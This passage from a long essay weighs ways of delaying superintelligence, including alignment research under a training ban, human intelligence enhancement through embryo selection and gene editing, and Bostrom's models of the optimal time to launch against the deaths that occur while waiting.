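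Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might give people firmer grounds for confidence, because they could check an AI's reasoning directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. But some researchers in the field have become less ambitious. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described moving a research team towards safety problems it could test on today's models.

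Researchers who expect superintelligence soon have good reason to put off work that might need twenty years, such as fully explaining how a network reaches its answers. Supporters of a long halt could reasonably take some encouragement from the fact that a ban would give researchers time for that work, but nobody knows whether more time would be enough.

### Doing the research under a ban

A ban on large training runs would still allow a lot of alignment research. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in half an hour. At that rate, the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried would have needed only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of training in total. Scher and colleagues would not require approval even for a single run of that size. But the agents needed a frontier model, so the timing of a halt matters. A halt in 2023 would have left researchers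 without this kind of help.

The restrictions on research could cause more trouble. Inspectors would treat any method missing from the approved list as evidence of forbidden research, so a researcher with a new way to make models honest might have to persuade American and Chinese officials before testing it in a run large enough to need approval. Officials would have some reason to hesitate, because better alignment often makes AI more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. AI agents that can search for ways to reduce deception could presumably also search for ways to increase capability, so inspectors would have to check what the agents were working on as well as how much compute they used.

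Alignment research would also need funding. Anthropic's researchers and fellows did much of the work described above, and a company that could no longer sell more capable models would have less reason to pay for it. Governments could take over, but they would have to keep funding the research for decades, even though the ban had made the problem seem remote.

### How the wait could go wrong

People might end the wait before the science is ready. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They also expect that world leaders may one day have to choose between the danger of somebody else's secret project and the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader leaning towards building would have a strong motive to decide that the exit conditions had been met, and vague conditions would make that easy.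 One critic of Plan A notes that in the failures the AI Futures Project imagines, the monitoring works but people explain the warnings away, as when regulators defer to the companies or officials underestimate a risk because they want their own programme to succeed.

Plan A would relieve some of this pressure by making people richer while they wait. The 80,000 Hours interview describes economic growth of about 85% in 2032–33, and a dividend that supports Americans when only 8% of them still have jobs. Voters might not be in a hurry to get superintelligence if expert-level AI were already curing diseases and funding their dividend. Under Plan S they would get much less, so their impatience would probably grow faster.

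The opposite danger is that nobody ever lifts the ban. An official who wrongly approved superintelligence might help kill everyone, while one who asked for five more years of research would attract little blame. Regulators already tend to refuse for this reason when far less is at stake. Requiring consensus would make refusal even easier. If a fifth of scientists believed no evidence could ever be sufficient, a 90% threshold would be impossible to meet.

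Over time, the ban could also erode the expertise needed to judge whether it should end. Scher and colleagues would stop universities from teaching the prohibited subjects. After forty years, almost everyone who had ever trained a frontier model would have retired, and their successors would know the work mainly from old papers. A small, closely watched international laboratory could preserve the skills, but it would also be the place best equipped to break the ban.

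If governments lifted the restrictions in stages, no one would have to approve superintelligence in a single decision. They could raise the limit slightly, study the new models for several years, and lower it again if they found something alarming. Researchers would also have stronger models to study. But each increase would look harmless compared with the last, and nobody can be sure which one would produce a system that people could no longer switch off.

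Plan A eventually delays superintelligence until the expert-level AIs judge it safe. Human officials would no longer have to make that judgement alone, but they would first have to decide that the AIs could be trusted with it.

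## Waiting for enhanced human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather rely on smarter people than on AIs to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve the problem would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think people could solve alignment in principle, but doubt that today's researchers can tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold.

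A few scientists have done better. Einstein worked out general relativity from a handful of clues, long before satellites carried clocks that could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still need years or decades to solve alignment, so governments would have to halt AI first. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

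They say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to explore other approaches too. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties, and if they cured diseases quickly, there would be less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

The plan can succeed only if biologists find a safe method and the people it produces grow up and do their research before the ban fails. Those people also need better judgement, not just higher test scores, and they have to want roughly what everyone else wants.

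### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy one method, embryo selection. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, reads their DNA and gives each one a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. It then implants the embryo with the best score. NPR reports that the company Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height, longevity and health risks.

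IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo, compared with choosing one at random, is roughly:

gain = 15 × i × √(v/2)

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings have half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population. The other term, i, is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one, about 1.54 for ten embryos.

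In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 11.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). They assumed that the IQs of one couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 and, in effect, that a genetic score could rank the embryos perfectly. No existing score is nearly that accurate. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses genetic data from the general population and puts the maximum gain at about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, uses comparisons between siblings, which exclude the effects of growing up in different families, and puts the maximum at 6.

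| Assumption | Variation explained (v) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scores, according to the critique | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| Best possible score, according to the critique | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Gwern's ceiling | 33% | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for going beyond selection, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. Few couples get even ten healthy embryos. In Gwern's model of real clinics, where many eggs and embryos fail, selection using the polygenic scores available in 2016 gained less than one point.

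Scores have improved since then. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes Herasight's 2025 predictor as worth six to nine points. That is more than the critique allows, partly because the estimate corrects for noise in short intelligence tests, which makes genes look more predictive. But Herasight sells the predictor, and academic results are more modest. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports a score that explains 12% of the variation in general ability at age 25. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, University of Melbourne researchers call such predictions extremely uncertain and expect a gain of perhaps a few points.

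Even a gain of nine IQ points would not produce anyone smarter than Einstein. If every child gained six points, about three and a half times as many people would have an IQ above 145. That might help science a lot, but the added researchers would be like ones who already exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such researchers to succeed.

### Selecting again and again

Larger gains would require many generations of selection in a few years. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009, technicians choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn the cells into sperm and eggs. They combine these to make new embryos, then repeat the process. Each round might take only six months, because no embryo has to grow into an adult before the next one. In theory, ten rounds at six points each would add 60 points in five years.

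The real gain would be smaller, because each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation. The scores would also become less reliable, since geneticists build them from data on ordinary people and very few people at the extremes exist to provide more data. The children would also be less closely related to their parents, because the method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding.

The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm in a laboratory. Scientists have done it in mice but not in people. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast from users of the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. Even then, one healthy baby would not be enough evidence to trust ten rounds of embryo selection.

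### Editing genes and connecting brains

*How to Make Superbabies* compares selection to flipping coins and hoping that most land on heads. Editing would let people turn the coins over. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so a large gain would need many edits in the same cell, and the Columbia team still produced mosaic embryos when making far fewer. Biologists might avoid this by editing stem cells in a dish, discarding any with errors and turning the rest into sperm or eggs, which again depends on making sperm and eggs in the lab. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

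Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults could consent. But many traits develop early. An essay from Stanford Law School notes that giving a tall adult the genes of a short one would barely change the adult's height. Intelligence may be less fixed than height, because the adult brain still changes as it learns, but gene editing would have to reach an enormous number of brain cells.

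Supporters of enhancement disagree about these routes. In the LessWrong discussion of "AI 2040", a reader asked why the scenario left out brain–computer interfaces (implants that exchange signals with a computer), which the reader thought might raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations. One of the scenario's authors replied that they did not expect implants to do this, and would probably have written a different scenario if they had. kman, a proponent of adult gene editing, described an earlier post on it as "very overly optimistic". kman now thinks adult editing needs big breakthroughs, both in editing and in getting the editor into the brain, and that germline engineering is much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but still plans to spend a year studying adult methods.

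Another participant thought that, in the first generation, germline methods were very likely to add 30 IQ points and fairly likely to add 45 to 90. The main doubt was whether the effects of so many genetic variants would keep adding up. That doubt deserves more weight than the participant gave it, because nobody has combined so many in one person.

### The timeline

*New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that a baby born with an enhanced genome would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, so one born in 2026 would start in about 2046–2051. People disagree much more about how long a method will take to develop. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay about how human intelligence amplification (HIA) could increase the risk from AI, one supporter guessed five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity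 Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, expects 15 to 30 years before wide use. Another commenter on the HIA essay guessed about fifty years in all, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before they tried anything stronger.

The table adds ten years for alignment research, which is at the low end of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Its last column gives a ban the same 3.3% yearly risk of failure as the superpower arms treaties.

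| Estimate | Years to a method | Years to grow up and train | Years of research | Total | Chance that the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded programme | 5–10 | 20–25 | 10 | 35–45 | 22–31% |
| Beren's figure for the method | 15–30 | 20–25 | 10 | 45–65 | 11–22% |
| One cautious generation first | About 50, including growing up | – | 10 | 60 | 13% |

With a yearly risk of 1%, the ban would have a 70% chance of lasting 35 years and a 52% chance of lasting 65. So the plan needs a ban much more durable than the superpower treaties were. The first decade of research is also unusually valuable, because developing the enhancement method in ten years instead of thirty would improve the plan's chances more than almost anything the enhanced people did later. Governments could start this research at once, whether or not they had agreed on a ban.

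Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI specialised in biology might speed up the work. It could not make children grow up any faster.

### Would higher IQ bring better judgement?

Geneticists can look for variants that raise IQ because they can test large numbers of people for it, but nobody has a comparable test of wisdom. The HIA essay accepts that methods like these can increase only what people can measure, and that this might have distorting effects. The trait Yudkowsky and Soares most want is the ability to know when you are wrong, which IQ tests do not directly measure.

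One commenter on the essay argued that intelligence does little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. The commenter said that millions of people have IQs above 145, but almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, is not. A defender replied that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence combined with other, unidentified traits, so raising IQ would still help the people who have those traits.

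tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is more hopeful. tsvibt works on human enhancement, and argues that cleverer AI developers would grasp the danger sooner, just as someone used to exponential growth takes fright at the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Developers would also find it hard to dismiss warnings from a crowd of people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were. tsvibt admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels close and concrete.

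The developers of frontier AI are already very intelligent, and many of them have heard the warnings and carried on. Another 40 IQ points might change their minds, but nobody has evidence about people that far beyond the present range. A partial remedy would be to give the enhanced adults hard problems with known answers, ask how confident they are, and recruit only those whose confidence matches their results. This would screen out overconfident people, though good calibration on old problems might not carry over to superintelligence.

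### Would they share ordinary human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". Modestly smarter people would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else, and other people have some practice at telling real kindness from fake kindness. They accept that an enhanced team might seize power, but think an institution could manage this risk if it chose visibly altruistic people, enhanced their intelligence slowly and set the right incentives.

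Beren thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Humans already scheme, and power often corrupts them. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version and read much of its reasoning, but they can't do any of this with a person. Each person is also different, so aligning one would not align the next. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about twenty years.

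They are largely describing different projects. Beren imagines people with IQs of perhaps 300, and calculates that a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million of them at $100,000 each. Ordinary people would soon depend on their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a research team, which the rest of society would outnumber and could dismiss. Beren also gives AI developers a lot of credit for tools that do not yet work reliably. Still, the smaller project would have to stay small, which may be difficult. The HIA essay assumes that any method would have to be open to everyone, because restricting it would be impractical and unjust. Governments could then choose who joined the alignment team, but they could not control who was enhanced.

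### What the other geniuses would do

Most enhanced people would not work on alignment, and some might work on advancing AI. MIRI raised this worry long before its leaders embraced enhancement. Its *New Paper* (2013) called it unclear whether iterated embryo selection would help or harm. The paper argued that a smarter humanity might be wiser, but that AI progress might gain more than safety progress because AI work is easier to divide among many people.

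The HIA essay, also by tsvibt, develops this argument, though tsvibt still favours enhancement. Brilliant people speed up research most when it lacks ideas rather than money or equipment. Training ever larger models mainly takes money and chips, whereas finding a different and more efficient kind of AI mainly takes ideas. That search needs only ordinary computers, so inspectors would also find it hardest to stop. Enforcing a law takes public persuasion and patient administration, which extra intelligence might speed up much less.

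Under a ban, enhanced researchers could seriously shorten the time available. If they raised the rate of algorithmic progress from 5% a year to 10%, a home computer would take about 40 to 55 years, rather than 80 to 105, to become as dangerous as a sixteen-chip cluster is now. Some of that time would be lost only after the researchers grew up, but that is when the alignment team would need its years or decades of calm.

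tsvibt's reply begins with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level happened to be the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. This is a reasonable starting point for the world in general. It is less persuasive for a world with a working ban, where the present level of intelligence has the particular advantage that people know the ban can survive it. tsvibt also argues that building AI safely takes more understanding than building it dangerously, so scarce good ideas should help safety more. That may be true, but a dangerous design still has to be found only once.

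Beren also argues that if neuroscientists learned enough about the brain to make sure enhanced people were trustworthy, they might learn enough to copy its methods in a computer. A ban might then have to restrict some of the research that enhancement depends on.

### Children, families and rival states

The children would bear the greatest medical risk, and they cannot consent to it. Genetic variants that raise IQ may have other effects that nobody has looked for. Geneticists also do not fully understand polygenic scores for IQ. In one analysis of British data, the effects of a child's own genes on IQ had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the parents' genes, when most people would expect a positive correlation. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer risk, does not recommend such screening on its own even for disease,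 partly because nobody knows its long-term effects on children.

The children would also have no obligation to work on alignment, and some might prefer other careers. If one in twenty chose alignment research, a team of a thousand would require twenty thousand births, which would cost about $2 billion at Beren's price. The money would be easy to find, but it would be harder to justify making large experimental changes to twenty thousand children to get a thousand researchers.

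Access would be unequal, at least at first, because rich families could pay sooner and the law already differs between countries. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, though with loopholes. It also reports that at least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, offer selection for intelligence. One supporter in the HIA discussion suggested developing stronger methods somewhere like Singapore or Costa Rica, where a large investment might persuade the government not to interfere.

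A government that refused enhancement could see a rival raise a generation of exceptional scientists. It would have about twenty years' warning but no quick way to catch up, except perhaps by building advanced AI. That could tempt it to break an AI treaty before any of the enhanced children had left school. Sharing the methods between countries would help, as long as voters in each country were willing to use them.

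### One taboo has to fall while another holds

Most countries still bar heritable gene editing, though the bar is weaker than it was. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal requires people to drop that restraint while keeping a much newer one on AI. The same scientists, religious leaders and voters would often decide on both. Someone who opposes superintelligence because people should not create their own successors has much the same reason to oppose genetically engineered geniuses.

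Arguments for relaxing the restraint on human enhancement could also weaken the restraint on AI. Supporters of enhancement would have to persuade the public that a frightening technology had become safe enough, that its benefits were too large to refuse, and that other countries would go ahead anyway. AI companies would be making the same arguments about superintelligence.

But people can accept one way of making children and still reject another. Before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the public approved of IVF about as little as it now approves of choosing embryos for intelligence, which 13% to 28% of people support in the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites. Approval of IVF then rose dramatically, yet the bar on human cloning, which formed later, has held. Embryo selection also doesn't change any genes, so parents might accept even repeated selection more readily than gene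 editing.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who dislike enhancement can still join them in shutting down frontier AI, and leave the argument about enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it postpones a disagreement about how the ban would end. A coalition that stopped AI and then outlawed enhancement would have to rely on unenhanced researchers to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider close to hopeless.

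Even if enhancement succeeded, the enhanced team would still have to design a superintelligence. The restraint on AI would therefore have to stay strong for forty or fifty years, then end when a small group of unusually intelligent people said they knew how to do it. A law with exit conditions could allow for this more easily than a taboo could. In either case, the public would have no easy way to tell whether the team was right, since the team would have been created because ordinary people could not judge such questions.

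## What waiting costs, and whether never building it would be a catastrophe

If governments held superintelligence back for forty or fifty years while researchers worked on alignment, a large share of the people now alive would die during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by Bostrom, weighs those deaths against the risk from AI. It says that about 170,000 people die every day, which would add up to nearly 1.9 billion in thirty years. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

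### The arithmetic for people now alive

Bostrom's paper counts only people who already exist. In its simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence today, with a probability x of killing everyone at once, would then raise life expectancy if:

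(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis. The calculation shows only when average life expectancy goes up.

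Several readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. The table shows how much the results depend on that figure. The last column uses Bostrom's medium discount rate, which gives each year of life 3% less weight than the year before.

| Life expectancy after launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | The same, with 3% discounting |
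|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1 billion years | Almost 100% | 45% |

So the 97% comes from the 1,400 years, but with discounting, it would hardly change if people lived for a billion years instead. It depends more on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, and soon enough to help people alive now.

### How long Bostrom's model would wait

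People can also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The risk at launch would still be about 19%, because by then the deaths from another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

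| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 50% | 50%, with 3% discounting | Risk starts at 95% | 95%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | 31 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 16 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

(The published table has 14 years where this one has 31, a misprint that a reader caught.) In the model, never launching is the best choice only when the risk is high and research does nothing to reduce it. The risk has to be above 97% without discounting, but 44% is enough with 3% discounting.

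Most of these waits are much shorter than a generation, but if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 36 years, or 97 with discounting. Someone who finds superintelligence as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares do could therefore accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still support a long ban. The 97-year figure shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because the model gives everybody the same chance of dying each year. It implies that about 9% of people alive today would still be alive after 97 years, when in reality almost nobody would be.

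Bostrom's fuller models lead him to prefer a late pause to an early one. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In his models, a pause of months or a few years at that point is often best, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a halt at today's level of AI would use up years when research is less productive.

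The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then under the formula someone with ten years left should wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left should wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose from a gamble, so giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier date. The date should be later if a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

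### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who complains in *Full speed ahead!* that it ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least obtain the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper does not discuss. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, but Häggström regards this as a way to disown conclusions that he invites readers to draw.

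In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that he does not claim the interests of existing people are all that matters. He thinks they are one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the method, but one reader showed that changing a single assumption alters the result substantially. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the original model is after eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%.

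The same reader also compared a policy that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The simple model rates them equally because both produce the same average life expectancy. Almost everyone would call the second policy monstrous, though it is arguably better because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat actively killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the results were equal. He may be right, but then life expectancy alone cannot settle the question.

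### Counting people who do not exist yet

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had calculated the loss from delay if possible future people count as much as living ones. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also exist as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

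Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favor extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. One percentage point of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one point is worth a delay of at least that long. By the same reasoning, a century's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

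The 2003 paper also concluded that people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway would have to balance safety against speed, since with a long delay many living people would die before they could benefit. The 2026 paper quantifies that part of the argument, so it is less of a reversal than it looks.

One can accept all of Bostrom's ethics and still doubt his figure of ten million years. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. If humanity faces a one-in-six chance of destruction this century and in every later one, it can expect to last only about 600 years after surviving the present danger. Cutting the present risk by one percentage point would then be worth six years. For it to be worth ten million, risk must become very low and stay low. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence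 could bring that about, and a world without one would have to find another way.

### Binder's rule

Waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed to everything else that could destroy it. The 2026 paper summarises a model from 2021 in which Binder balances the two. The only aim in this model is for humanity to survive until it has built superintelligence safely. People should keep waiting as long as the chance of success is growing faster, in proportion to its size, than the yearly background risk, λ. If AI risk falls at a continuous rate r, they should stop waiting when:

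AI risk = λ / (λ + r)

The examples below start from an AI risk of 50%.

| Yearly background risk | Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk at launch | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.01% | 81 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years |
| 3.4% | 10% | 24% | 7 years |

Ord's estimates correspond roughly to a background risk of 0.1% a year. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with more than half of that coming from AI. A reviewer of *The Precipice* pointed out that a more sceptical treatment of such thin evidence could give one in 1,000 instead, or about 0.001% a year. With either figure, if AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, humanity should wait for more than a generation.

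The last two rows show why the people in charge might not wait that long. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war faces a background risk even if humanity would survive the war. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, it will want to launch superintelligence after 17 years, with a 9% chance of killing everyone. The last row adds the 3.3% yearly rate at which the superpower arms treaties ended, and treats any breakdown of the ban as fatal. That is pessimistic, but it shows that long waits make sense only if the ban is unlikely to break down.

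If the background risk never falls, humanity is certain to perish eventually, so under the rule even a very risky attempt at superintelligence is better than never trying. A permanent ban can be the safest policy only if people keep reducing that risk by other means.

### What happens in the meantime

During the wait, nuclear weapons would remain and biology would keep advancing. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but not end humanity are far more likely. Bostrom counts these as a large harm to people now alive, and notes that a pause would also prolong the danger from whatever AI already exists.

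Economic growth might slow as well. New ideas come from researchers, and the supply of researchers depends on population. The economist Charles Jones has shown that in standard models of growth, if fertility stays below replacement, knowledge stops growing and living standards level off while the population dwindles. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s. If women then had 1.5 children each on average, each generation would be a little under three quarters the size of the last, and the population would fall from ten billion to about 350 million within ten generations. If AI could do research, new ideas would no longer depend on population, which is one reason a ban on more capable AI would be harmful.

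The philosopher William MacAskill worries that a civilisation could stagnate after learning to make engineered plagues but before learning to defend itself against them, which would leave it stuck in danger. He compares it to a climber halfway up a cliff without a rope, who gains nothing by staying put. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which Bostrom also summarises, richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period even if it raised the risk at first.

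Growth is not always worth the risk, though. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. In earlier work, Jones found that this can justify slowing growth in a rich society to improve safety. In a 2024 paper about AI, he found that a planner would tolerate far more risk if AI also reduced mortality. The best argument for hurrying is therefore medical, and it would be much weaker against a ban that still allowed rapid progress in medicine.

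### How much narrower tools could replace

Most of the proposed bans, including the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would still allow progress in medical AI and ordinary biology. If that progress doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula would rise from nine years to 15, assuming a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

An effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years for superintelligence, with a lower risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. They could start waiting as soon as they were confident the treatment was coming. But he thinks progress on longevity has been slow, and new treatments need long trials before they reach most of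 the world.

As a reader complained, the paper never estimates how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because Bostrom accepts that the treatment could push the best date back considerably. Supporters of a ban could also push for more spending on ageing research, which would reduce the number of deaths during the wait and give voters less reason to demand that the wait end.

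Narrower tools could reduce the background risk too. Cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and better detection of new diseases all help protect against engineered pandemics, and none requires superintelligence. They might not be enough, because the same advances in biology also help attackers. A falling population is harder to offset. Today's AI already makes researchers more productive, but a fixed boost to each researcher's productivity cannot make up for a continuing decline in their number.

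### Ord's long reflection

Some harms of waiting grow with time, but a permanent ban would do a different kind of harm. Ord thinks that if humanity gave up technological progress for good, it would lose nearly all of its potential. He proposes instead that humanity proceed slowly. It would first reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there, then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is worth having. It would do nothing irreversible until this long reflection was over.

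Durable restraint resembles the long reflection, since both put off an irreversible step while people think. But Ord wants safety to come first. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection, compared with 99% at a risk of 0.001% a year. So a ban on superintelligence could give people time for a long reflection only if they also dealt with engineered pandemics and the other large risks. They would also have to be free to reach any conclusion, including that they should build superintelligence, and a taboo would make that difficult.

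It is also less clear that giving up superintelligence alone would forfeit humanity's potential. Bostrom's lower figure in *Astronomical Waste* assumes only biological humans living around other stars, which people might reach without superintelligence, given enough time. His higher figure, 10¹⁶ times as large, requires simulated people run on vast computers that any strict ban on AI would probably forbid. A permanent ban would therefore lose almost everything if simulated lives are as good as biological ones, but it might be no great loss if they have no value.

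### The case for never building it

Few serious writers defend a permanent ban at length. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually. The case for a permanent ban is scattered across shorter remarks, many of them replies to Bostrom's paper.

Some people do not want what superintelligence offers. One reader of the paper observed that many people, religious or not, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and might dislike a world transformed by superintelligence almost as much as the end of humanity. Another asked whether ten happy people who never age are so much better than ten happy people who have children and die. Someone who thinks they are not would see the 170,000 daily deaths as sad, but not as an emergency that justifies risking everyone.

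Others object to losing control. Jan Kulveit wrote that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could explain things better than anyone does now, and that most people already depend on devices and institutions they don't understand. This only partly answers the objection, because people who can't explain a telephone still live in a society that humans run. A superintelligence's explanations, however good, would not give people back the decisions it had taken over. One participant thought that, for now and maybe for ever, humans should become more capable themselves instead of handing the world to "some aliens", as long as people could reconsider together later.

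A third group fears outcomes worse than extinction. Bostrom's model treats death as the worst result, but a superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel people could keep others in misery for a very long time. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might refuse even a small chance of that, however good the likely outcome. But lasting tyranny could also arise without superintelligence, so the refusal makes sense only if superintelligence would make such misery more likely or much worse.

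A human-scale future could still be very large. If ten billion people were alive at any time, each living about 80 years, and Earth stayed habitable for another 500 million years, about 6 × 10¹⁶ more people would be born, roughly half a million times as many as have ever lived. But if the background risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and about 125 billion more people would be born, roughly as many as have lived so far. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have as much reason as Ord to care about pandemics and nuclear war.

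### Where the two sides part

A simple comparison separates the disagreements about facts from those about values. Let a be the best chance that superintelligence will ever have of going well, S the chance that humanity would survive indefinitely without it, and v the value of a human-scale future as a fraction of the value of a future with aligned superintelligence. If a failed launch is worth nothing, never building it is better when:

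S × v > a

Suppose the background risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its current level each year as people improve their defences. The total risk over all future years is then about 10%, so S is about 90%. Suppose also that researchers can never get the risk from superintelligence below 20%, so a is 80%. Someone who thinks a human-scale future is just as good as one with superintelligence (v = 1) should support a permanent ban, but someone who thinks it is only a tenth as good (v = 0.1) should want to build superintelligence even if its chance of going well were as low as 10%.

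These two people agree about every probability, so alignment research would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether more lives, longer lives and new kinds of mind make the future better without limit, and whether humans lose something important when they are no longer in charge. Someone who thinks that loss is large could set v above 1 and refuse superintelligence even if it were certain to do as its makers intended.

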